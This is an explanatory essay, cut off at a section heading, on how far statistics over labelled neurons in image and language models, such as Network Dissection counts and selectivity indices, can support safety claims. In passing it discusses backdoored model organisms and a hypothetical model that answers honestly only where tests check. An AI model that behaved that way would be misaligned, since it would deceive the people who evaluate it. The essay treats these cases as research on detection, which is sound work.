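# What population-level statistics over neurons can and cannot tell us about AI safety

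## Neurons, labels and the step from counts to safety

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside trained neural networks. One approach is to write a short description of each neuron, the network's smallest working part, and then compute a statistic over many neurons at once. Such a population-level statistic might be the share of neurons that detect something nameable, or the change in that share from the network's early stages to its late ones. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a language model that anyone can download, have one main job. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's output.

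The 90% figure alone is of little help to someone deciding whether that model is safe to use. It measures how easily a person can describe the model's parts, and a part that helps to write malware may be just as easy to describe as one that picks out French verbs. Getting from the figure to a conclusion about safety takes further steps, and any of them can fail even if the figure is correct.

### Inside the network

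A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The resulting number is its activation. Neurons at the same stage of the network form a layer. In an image network, "neuron" here means one filter, a small pattern-matcher that the network runs over every position in the picture. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has said that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but do not know why it results in the behaviour they see, which makes it hard to certify that a model is safe.

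A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer takes in this vector and adds something to it. Part of the addition comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and part from an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token separately. The neurons in the debate of 2026 are the hidden elements of these MLP blocks, and a large model has more than a million of them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe the contribution of one neuron compactly: it adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. If *x* is the stream as it enters the block, *aᵢ* the activation of neuron *i* and *vᵢ* its fixed vector, then

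*x* (after) = *x* (before) + *a₁v₁* + *a₂v₂* + … + *aₙvₙ*

The activations vary with the text, but the vectors are fixed after training. In most current models an activation can also be negative, in which case the neuron pushes the stream in the direction −*vᵢ*. One neuron can therefore have two different functions, one for each sign, which is the reason for counting poles rather than whole neurons.

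### What a label is

A neuron's label is a word or sentence that describes what makes the neuron activate or what it contributes. Much of the trouble with labels comes from confusing the two. Researchers usually label a neuron by what activates it. They run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and ask a person or another language model what the passages have in common. For image networks, Network Dissection (2017) instead uses a program to compare the places where a neuron responds with outlines that people have drawn around objects. A neuron counts as a concept detector if its match with a named concept clears a chosen threshold. Some researchers instead report selectivity, which is how much more strongly the neuron responds to one class or concept than to others. To label what a neuron contributes, researchers use its fixed vector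 to work out which next tokens it makes more likely.

A label is a hypothesis, however it was made, but some labels have survived a great deal of testing. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves. When they generated images to make the neurons fire as strongly as possible, the images contained curves. They also looked at the photographs that made the neurons fire, showed the neurons artificial curves of many shapes, and rotated pictures until one neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. They traced the weights leading into the neurons and checked how later neurons used the output. Finally, they built a curve detector by setting the weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They still allowed that some rare second kind of image might make the same neurons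 fire.

Nobody can repeat this by hand for a million neurons, so a total over a whole network must rely on much less evidence about each one, usually a batch of passages and one automated guess.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

InceptionV1 also contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle feature that these share and found none; the generated images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Such neurons make a network hard to reason about because their ambiguity multiplies. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them could link any of 25 pairs of meanings.

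The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so pairing them adds no capacity, but a thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs. Because the pairs overlap, concepts can interfere with each other. When a cat sits on a chair, all three neurons fire, including the pair that means "bread".

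In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this kind of confusion "interference" and show, using very small artificial networks, when it is worth tolerating. They gave a network five features (properties of the input) but only two dimensions to store them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, the network stored extra features in overlapping directions, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. In a related experiment, many neurons had one primary feature, which produced their strongest activations, and secondary features that produced only weaker ones. A label based on the strongest examples would miss the secondary features.

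Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, but the theory that superposition explains them is disputed for real language models. Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, now holds that he and others misread the classic evidence. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026) accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and add that whether a given neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one chooses to call a single concept.

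The dispute matters for counting because, if a model spreads its concepts over many neurons, a list of neuron labels is not a list of the model's concepts, and a dangerous concept could be present with no neuron named after it. This worry led much of the field to use sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, with only a few active at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which comes from outside Goodfire, gives evidence that sparse autoencoders may be less necessary than they seemed. It found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, so a description in terms of neurons need not involve more parts. This supports studying neurons but leaves open whether their labels are right.

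### Why people hope that totals will help

Behavioural tests cover only the behaviours that somebody thought to test. Elhage and colleagues hoped that listing every feature in a network would let researchers make claims about all or none of them, and give some protection against problems that no one had anticipated. A population-level statistic provides less information than a full list, but it still covers the whole network rather than only the part a researcher found interesting.

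Counting neuron labels also takes little effort once a program writes them, because each further neuron requires only some computing time. A probe, by contrast, is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, and it first needs labelled examples of that property. The same neuron statistic can also be computed for different models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) did this for 23 open models, which would be impractical with studies of single circuits done by hand.

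How useful a total is depends on the safety question. The easiest question is what the model does on ordinary inputs, the requests it receives every day. A harder one is what it does on rare inputs: a prompt written to break its rules, a trigger phrase that someone planted in its training data, or a situation that did not exist when it was trained. The hardest is what the model aims at. Two models might answer every test prompt identically, one because training made it honest and the other because training taught it that honest-looking answers score well. They would behave differently only where lying was advantageous and no test checked for it.

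Neuron totals come from running a model on a sample of text, so they bear most directly on the question about ordinary inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) challenged the Goodfire work on this point, asking which texts its results came from and suggesting others on which to repeat them. These include gibberish, tokens known to produce bizarre output, malicious prompts, and puzzles whose pattern the model has to learn on the spot. A safety reviewer would most want the labels to hold on these inputs, but a sample of everyday text may contain almost none of them.

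### Four links between a label and a safety claim

An argument from "90% of neuron poles have one main job" to a conclusion about safety needs all of the following:

1. The label is right.
2. The count over labels is meaningful.
3. The labelled neurons cause the behaviour they are named for.
4. The total carries information about rare behaviour, deception or goals.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that adds the token "John" when the text concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect on the output is clear, but its automated label, which describes when it activates, does not mention John. Anyone searching the labels for this effect would miss the neuron.

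Errors like that affect the count, and they need not cancel out. Cammarata reports that the tool behind the 90% estimate misread a neuron for the Titanic. The neuron seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next, which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. The tool has this limitation on every neuron, so a larger sample does not correct for it. A count also needs a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several standard methods can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks, which have not learned anything. (The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish.) A high share of describable neurons is impressive only if the same procedure gives a low share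 for an untrained network.

Even a total that involves no labels can mislead, depending on how it is expressed. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The share makes larger models sound simpler, but the number is what matters to a person who has to inspect those neurons.

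The third link, causation, can fail even when a label fits every example. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, describes two features that fire on the same token in a prompt asking for the colour of grass. Both have similar top examples about the colour green, and both promote green-related words. By the usual evidence they would get the same label, yet they affect the model's behaviour differently. These are features of a trained stand-in for the MLP blocks, not neurons, but researchers label neurons from the same sort of evidence, so neuron labels can have the same problem. Researchers can test causal effects by intervening on the model. In ablation, they switch a neuron off, usually by fixing its activation at zero, and look for what changes. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the model's activations and look for a shift in behaviour.

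The last step is from the total to conclusions about deception, goals and rare behaviour. Elhage and colleagues described the difficulty in 2022. A model that represents the world has to represent deception too, if only to follow the plot of a spy novel, so we can't expect to show that it has no feature for deceptive behaviour. We would need to show instead that such features play no part in particular circuits, which depends on how features are connected, and a count of labels doesn't include that information.

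In later experiments, Shone and Dunlap studied model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test detection methods on them. Some had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after the extra training and found that the training reused functions the neurons already had. If so, the number of neurons with each label could be nearly the same in the sound model and the compromised one. The neurons did help an auditor find the hidden behaviours, but through a comparison of individual neurons across the two versions, which totals don't record.

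## How image-network units are labelled and counted

Researchers were counting labelled neurons in image classifiers almost a decade before the debate over language models. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) set out the best-known method. It involves a choice at every step, and the final count depends on all of these choices. Papers on image networks usually call a neuron a unit. Each unit is a filter, so it outputs a grid of activations for each image, showing where in the image the unit responds.

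### From photographs to a count

The method needs a list of concepts and pictures that show where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged five existing image collections into one called Broden. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same project, gives a total of 1,197 concepts, including 584 kinds of object and eleven colours, along with scenes, textures, materials and parts of objects. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but a scene or texture label covers the whole image. A pixel can carry several labels, so one in the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Some concepts have far more examples than others. The average colour has 59,250 sample images, while the average scene has 38.

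Bau and colleagues then ran each network on the Broden images and recorded what every unit did. For each unit *k* they found the threshold *Tₖ* that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image:

P(*aₖ* > *Tₖ*) = 0.005

Each unit has its own threshold, so even a unit whose output is generally weak can reach it. The grid of activations is coarser than the photograph, so the method enlarges the grid by interpolation and then marks every pixel at or above the threshold. The marked pixels, *Mₖ*, are the region where the unit counts as active.

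The next step compares this region with *L꜀*, the pixels that carry the label *c*. The score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them:

IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*Mₖ* ∩ *L꜀*| / Σ |*Mₖ* ∪ *L꜀*|

Both sums run over the whole dataset, except for images that have no label in the same category as *c*. A score of 1 means the two regions coincide exactly. A unit counts as a detector for the concept if its score exceeds 0.04. If a unit passes for several concepts, it is labelled with only the top-ranked one. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts with at least one detector in it. They call this the number of unique detectors, so ten units that all detect dogs add only one to the count.

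Suppose that a unit lights up 1,000 pixels across the dataset, airplanes cover 800 pixels, and 100 pixels are in both regions. The union is 1,000 + 800 − 100 = 1,700 pixels, so the IoU is 100/1,700 = 0.059. The unit counts as an airplane detector even though 90% of the pixels it lights up are not on airplanes and it misses seven-eighths of the airplane pixels. An overlap of 70 pixels would have been enough for it to count. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) reports the same mean IoU, 0.059, for units in an image classifier when each is given its best single-concept label.

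### Is 0.04 too low?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds these numbers unimpressive. Even the best example units in *Network Dissection* reach an IoU of only about 30%, and Bau and colleagues do not explain why they set the threshold at 4%. In ResNet, the architecture with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of units pass that threshold. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit, while "airplane" matches as many as 37. Freiesleben also objects that overlap shows, at most, that a unit is active when the concept is present. Showing that the unit represents the concept would require switching it off and finding that this damages the network's use of the concept.

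The objection about removal is right, and IoU scores can't be used to answer it. But the low scores are less damning than they look, because IoU is a harsh measure. Two regions of equal size that share 46% of their pixels have an IoU of only 30%. The 0.5% rule also limits many scores. If a unit lights up 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU is at most 0.005/0.05 = 0.1, even when every lit pixel falls inside the concept. Such a unit cannot reach 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, or for one that covers less than 0.02%, since the overlap cannot be larger than the concept. A low score may therefore reflect the size of the concept more than any fault in the unit.

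Comparing the overlap with chance also helps. In the worked example, 1,000 lit pixels are 0.5% of the total, so the dataset has 200,000 pixels, and airplanes cover 0.4% of them. If the lit pixels were scattered at random, about four would fall on airplanes, but 100 do. This factor of 25 somewhat overstates the evidence, because pixels come in clumps and the label is the best match out of nearly 1,200. Still, an IoU of 0.059 is decent evidence that the unit has something to do with airplanes, though "airplane" is a poor description of everything the unit responds to.

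*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a real airplane unit that fits this reading. Unit 150 is in a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, including airfields and hangars, without any label for airplanes. Its IoU with airplanes was 9.0%. Bau and colleagues then used the unit's peak activation to test for airplanes in a different set of photographs, with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. This measure gives airplane pictures and all other pictures equal weight, so guessing would score 50%. The unit can therefore detect whether a picture contains an airplane fairly well, even though it matches the airplane's outline poorly. In a collection where airplanes are rare, it would still raise many false alarms.

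The count leaves out whatever else a unit responds to. Mu and Andreas described units with logical combinations of concepts, and the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for combinations of ten. One apparent bullring detector turned out to detect fields in general. They inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic. *Network Dissection* can count a unit of either kind as one detector with one name. It also ignores the weaker 99.5% of each unit's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) includes these by dividing activations into ranges, from weakest to strongest, and labelling each range separately.

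IoU has held up reasonably well. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring how well a label fits a neuron. They corrupted correct labels, either by deleting half of the places where the concept occurs or by adding an equal number of false ones, and checked whether the score fell. IoU was one of five measures that passed both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as a minimum requirement. Measures using the full range of activations did somewhat better than those that reduce each activation to on or off, as IoU does, probably because that reduction loses information and no single threshold suits every neuron.

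There is also sampling error, which matters when the bar is as low as 0.04. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the measured IoU as an estimate of the value one would get from unlimited images. If *n* is the number of independent examples in which the unit is active or the concept is present, then with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

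√( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* )

Covering all 1,197 concepts at once with 95% confidence means setting δ to 0.05/1,197. Getting the error down to 0.04 then takes about 3,400 independent examples. The average scene concept in Broden has only 38 images, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. The formula gives a worst case, so the actual error is usually smaller, but for rare concepts a score just above 0.04 is weak evidence. Yan and colleagues also relabelled units in ResNet-50 100 times, each time on a new random sample of the test images. The labels from *Network Dissection* were more stable than those from CLIP-Dissect, a newer method that uses a model of both images and text.

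### What the rankings can support

Bau and colleagues defend their cut-off on the grounds that a different one would change the number of detectors in every network but leave the networks in the same order. This supports comparisons such as "ResNet has more unique detectors than AlexNet", but not claims about a single network, such as "half of its units are interpretable", because that figure changes with the cut-off.

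Other choices do change the order of the networks. Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first by number of unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. When they divide that number by the number of units in the layer, VGG ranks first. They prefer the raw count because it better measures the variety of concepts in a network, though they accept that it may favour large networks.

The activation threshold also affects the labels. When Zhou and colleagues loosened it beyond the top 0.5%, more units received labels for colours and textures. Two units that had seemed to detect paintings and horses both became detectors of brown. This is expected because a larger active region raises the highest possible IoU for concepts that fill much of the image. A tighter threshold lost some of the objects. For the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues used the top 1%, a list of 1,825 concepts, and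 a segmentation model (a program that outlines objects) in place of Broden's labels. They found units for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Because the methods differ, these counts are not directly comparable with those from 2017.

A unit with a clear function may go unlabelled because Broden has no matching concept. A unit that responds to the corner of a room will score badly for this reason, and one that responds to the legs of wooden stools may overlap too little with "chair" to pass. The method will also miss concepts that several units represent jointly, because it scores each unit separately. The count can therefore be too low, although the lenient cut-off can make it too high.

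Bau and colleagues checked their labels against human judgement. They showed crowdworkers the 15 image patches that activated a unit most and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The comparison leaves out units for which people had found no valid description (62 of the 256 in the last layer). Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that a test showing only the strongest examples cannot catch a label that is too broad. For example, if a unit responds to cats and dogs, its top pictures all fit the label "animal" as well as "pet".

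### Rotating a layer without changing the output

Even a perfect count of nameable units would not determine what the network does, as Bau and colleagues prove in a short argument.

Split the network at the layer of interest. Let *f* be everything up to and including that layer and *g* everything after it, so that the output for an image *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, *f*(*x*) contains 256 numbers for each position in the image, one per unit. Now take a rotation matrix *Q*, which turns these 256 axes without stretching anything. Its transpose *Qᵀ* turns them back, so *QᵀQ* is the identity. Replace the layer by *r* = *Qf*(*x*), and replace the later part by *g′*(*r*) = *g*(*Qᵀr*). The new network's output is

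*g′*(*Qf*(*x*)) = *g*(*QᵀQf*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*))

which is the old output, for every possible image.

Suppose unit A responds to dogs and unit B to cars, and we rotate them by 45 degrees. The new units are (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2. The first responds to both dogs and cars, so it has no single clear meaning. The rotation loses no information, because later layers can recover A by subtracting the second new unit from the first and dividing by √2. In a layer of 256 units, each new unit is a mixture of all 256 old ones, and most such mixtures match no concept on the list.

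Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. When they tried partial rotations, the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count dropped in both.

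They also tested whether a network could learn from a rotated layer without being given the matrix that undoes the rotation. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet, then reset and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original layer and 51.7% with the rotated one.

The count alone cannot support a conclusion about behaviour. The original network and its rotated copy give the same output for every input, yet one has five times as many unique detectors as the other. Any safety property that depends only on outputs, such as whether the network has a hidden trigger, must be the same for both. The count might still be statistically linked to behaviour among ordinarily trained networks, since engineers do not normally rotate a layer after training, but anyone who relies on such a link has to show that it exists.

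The same experiment supports the study of individual neurons. Bau and colleagues write that the default assumption had been that a single unit is no more interpretable than a random mixture of units. If concepts lay in most directions, rotating the axes would have replaced one set of nameable units with another and left the count about the same. The count fell steeply instead, which suggests that training had aligned many concepts with individual units. A unit is a better place to look for a concept than a random direction, even though the number of nameable units does not determine what the network does.

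Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) offer a reason in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. Many image networks apply a function called ReLU to each unit separately, replacing negative numbers with zero. One can reorder the units before this step, or multiply each by a positive number, and undo the change afterwards. A general rotation before ReLU cannot be undone afterwards. Suppose two units have values (1, −1) on one image and (2, −2) on another. ReLU turns these into (1, 0) and (2, 0), which later layers can tell apart. After the 45-degree rotation above, the first new unit is zero on both images and the second is negative on both, so ReLU turns both pairs into (0, 0) and later layers can no longer distinguish them. (Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by rotating after ReLU.) ReLU therefore makes the individual units' axes different from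 other directions, and training can exploit that difference.

If this explanation is right, the axes should not be special where no such function acts. Godfrey and colleagues tested this with the labelling method from *Network Dissection*. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies ReLU to the output of each block, the share of interpretable units fell under rotation, as before. In a version they trained without that ReLU, the share stayed level. In ConvNeXt, a newer architecture that also lacks a function at this point, the share rose. Even before rotation, these last two networks had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50.

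The 80% result depends on which part of the network one rotates, so it is not a general fact about neural networks. In a language model, MLP neurons pass through such a function one at a time, but the residual stream does not. By Godfrey and colleagues' reasoning, the neurons are the more promising place to look for individually meaningful units, though their experiments covered only image networks.

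### Batch normalisation, width and retraining

Ordinary changes to training, like the artificial rotation, can change the number of detectors while barely affecting accuracy. Bau and colleagues trained several versions of AlexNet on the same 205 kinds of scene. Three that differed only in their random starting weights all reached about 50.0% accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors, so the count is not mostly noise. Another version used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a common average and spread. It was slightly more accurate, at 50.5%, but had markedly fewer detectors.

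Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training, with an effect like that of the random rotation. They did not test this, and Godfrey and colleagues' mathematics gives it only limited support. In a network with ReLU, batch normalisation adds freedom to rescale each unit but not to rotate the axes. Training might still drift towards mixed units for some other reason. The batch normalisation case is also weaker than the rotation argument in one respect, because two networks with similar accuracy can make different mistakes, while the rotated network makes exactly the same mistakes as the original.

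Wider networks, by contrast, had more unique detectors. Bau and colleagues removed the fully connected layers at the end of AlexNet, tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768, and averaged each unit's activations over the image before the final prediction. This network had many more unique detectors than the standard one, and its accuracy was 0.5 percentage points lower. Because they changed the end of the network as well as its width, the extra detectors may not all be due to width. Increasing the layer to 1,024 and then 2,048 units added few new concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that recognising scenes requires only a limited number. Zhou and colleagues also widened most of the earlier layers. That version gained detectors too, but its accuracy was about 0.5 points higher than the standard network's.

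The number of unique detectors also reflects only the net result of any changes, so a network could in principle exchange half its concepts for others and keep the same total. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object-trained AlexNet on scenes, 117 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer changed their concept. One that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. When they retrained from scenes to objects, 121 units changed.

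### Detector counts and accuracy on new tasks

Bau and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on activations from the last convolutional layer of each of several networks to recognise 40 kinds of human action, which none of the networks had been built to do. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to give better accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency on three other image collections, two of scenes and one of objects.

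The correlation between the number of object detectors and transfer performance is hard to interpret because the networks fall into two clusters. Those trained on large sets of labelled images have many object detectors and transfer well, while those trained without human labels (for example, by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs) have few and transfer badly. A gap between two clusters can produce a positive correlation even if the count predicts little within either cluster. The networks also differ in architecture, which could affect both the count and transfer performance.

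The best network for recognising actions was also an exception. It was ResNet-152 trained on the ImageNet collection of objects, and it had fewer unique object detectors than the same architecture trained on scenes. Bau and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends on how well the concepts suit the new task as well as on how many there are. This fits with another result, that a network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never saw colour in its input.

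Rotating a layer would remove most of its detectors without changing accuracy on the new task, so the alignment of concepts with single units can't be what makes these layers useful for new tasks. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Rotating the weights in the same way as the layer gives exactly the same scores without making the weights larger, so training finds an equally good classifier. More likely, training on large labelled collections produces both the useful information and, in networks like these, units that people can name.

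## Why measures of selectivity disagree

*Network Dissection* scores a unit by how well its active region overlaps an object. A simpler test, which doesn't require object outlines, compares the unit's response to one class of photographs with its response to all the others. Researchers make this comparison in several ways, and the same unit can score near the top on one measure and near the bottom on another.

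### One unit, several scores

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a formula from neuroscience, the class selectivity index:

selectivity = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

Here *μ*₁ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and *μ*₂ is its mean activation on all other classes. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, when the unit has the same mean for every class, to 1, when only one class activates it. A unit that averages 1.0 on its top class and 0.1 on the others has an index of 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82.

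Precision depends only on a unit's strongest responses. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that most activated a unit and asked people what the images had in common. They called the unit an object detector if more than 75% of the images showed the same thing. Localist selectivity is far stricter, because it requires every image of a class to activate the unit more than any image outside the class does.

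Other measures treat the unit as an alarm. One picks a threshold and counts two things. The hit rate is the share of the class's images that exceed the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that exceed it. Then

informedness = hit rate − false-alarm rate

A unit that responds at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

Suppose the example unit is tested on 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, and its response exceeds a threshold for half the images in its best class and 2% of the other images. Its informedness is 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48, which is fairly high. But half of the class is 500 images, while 2% of the other 999,000 is 19,980, so only 2.4% of the 20,480 images above the threshold belong to the class. The unit is clearly not localist. Its precision could still be 1.0 if the 60 strongest responses all come from the right class, because the other 940 images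 in that class don't affect precision.

The 2.4% figure is low mainly because the class is rare. If half of the test images came from the class, 96% of the images that activated the unit above the same threshold would belong to the class (0.50/0.52).

### Butterflies and buses

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied all of these measures to the same units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They examined 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7). To measure precision, they used each photograph's ImageNet class instead of human raters.

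The study found no localist units. In fc7, the selectivity index exceeded 0.9 for 1,487 units, but precision exceeded 0.9 for only 14.

Unit 1199 in fc6 shows how such differences arise. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were Monarch butterflies, and its index was 0.92. By the 2015 standard it is a Monarch detector. But those 59 are less than 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs but also many other images. At the threshold with the highest informedness (0.82), nearly all the images that passed were not Monarchs.

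The highest informedness of any unit was 0.91, again for Monarchs. Gale and colleagues give this unit a "false alarm rate" of over 99%, by which they mean the share of its responses that are to other images. The usual false-alarm rate is the share of other images that the unit responds to, which can be at most 9% when informedness is 0.91. The reported figure looks slightly too high. Nine per cent of the 720,295 other images is about 65,000, and there are at most 1,241 Monarchs, so no more than about 98% of the unit's responses could be false alarms. The correction makes little practical difference, because the unit could still respond to about fifty other images for every Monarch. Gale and colleagues found no unit for which the share of false alarms was below 96%.

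They also ranked images by how strongly a unit responded to them, then measured what share of a class appeared before the first image from another class. For the best unit, in fc7, that share was 8% of the Monarchs. The same unit had a precision of 0.97.

The index can be misleading even about a unit's strongest responses. Unit 31 in fc7 had the highest index in any hidden layer, 0.94, but the class that gave it that score supplied only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most. This happens because many activations are zero. Unit 1199 in fc6, for example, outputs exactly zero for about 83% of the photographs. When most images score zero, the mean for images outside a class is tiny, so the class needs only a modest mean to get a high index. Several classes can have a high index for the same unit. Unit 0 in fc7 has an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common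 class among its top images is orangutans, at 14%. Across fc7, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best, so a high index is weak evidence that a unit responds mainly to one class.

The index can also be too low. Gale and colleagues constructed a unit that responds strongly to everything and slightly more strongly to one class. The images that activate it most all come from that class, yet its index is 0.06.

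Finally, Gale and colleagues tested 49 published "object detectors", units that Zhou and colleagues had used *Network Dissection* to label as bus detectors. The units came from a VGG-16 and a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, and a GoogLeNet trained on objects. Gale and colleagues measured the units' responses to 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 were of buses. For each unit, at most 58 of the 100 images that activated it most were of buses. In the GoogLeNet trained on objects, the unit with the best overlap score for buses had no bus images in its top 100.

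Gale and colleagues conclude that image classifiers of this type do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They accept that this depends partly on what "detector" means, and mention a moderate standard under which hits must outnumber both misses and false alarms. With 1,000 equal classes, even that standard requires a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or less. This is fair for a unit that is supposed to recognise buses by itself, but too strict for testing whether the unit carries information about buses, since 58 buses in the top 100 is nearly 200 times what chance would give.

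### Units as partial evidence

The best reply to Gale and colleagues is that a hidden unit does not have to recognise anything on its own. Bau and colleagues (2020) measured each unit's importance by switching units off, a method covered in a later section. They found that the four units most important for recognising ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. A snow unit alone detects ski resorts poorly, because many snowy places are not ski resorts, but snow, mountains and houses together are good evidence of one.

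Combining units can make their responses much more precise. Suppose three units like the one in the worked example each have a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, with independent errors. All three respond to 12.5% of the class (125 images) and 0.0008% of the other images (about eight). Of the images that activate all three, 94% belong to the class, compared with 2.4% for one unit alone. The errors of real units tend to overlap, so the actual gain will be smaller. But the next layer can combine hundreds of units, and it can weight them instead of requiring all of them to respond.

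The airplane unit from the previous section has a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. Airplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so if the unit is equally accurate on airplanes and on everything else, only about 1% of the ImageNet pictures that activate it above its threshold would show an airplane. It is therefore reasonable for Bau and colleagues to say that the unit has learned something about airplanes and for Gale and colleagues to deny that it detects them.

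Which description matters depends on the use. Partial evidence matters for understanding how a network reaches its answers. But a unit like this one is close to useless as an alarm for a rare event, such as a request for help with a weapon, because too many of its alarms would be false.

Rarity does not explain every case of low precision. *Failure by Interference* (2025) measured how often each neuron and attention head in a language model promoted a bracket completion when that completion was right, and how often when it was wrong. The test contained equal numbers of both cases, so a unit like the one in the worked example would have scored 96% on precision. In CodeLlama-7b and GPT-2 Small, most components had both a low hit rate and low precision. A few had a high hit rate, but none had high precision. This is one narrow task, and it concerns what neurons contribute to the output, not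 what activates them. Still, it suggests that these models build their answers from many individually unreliable components.

### Judging a language-model neuron by its top examples

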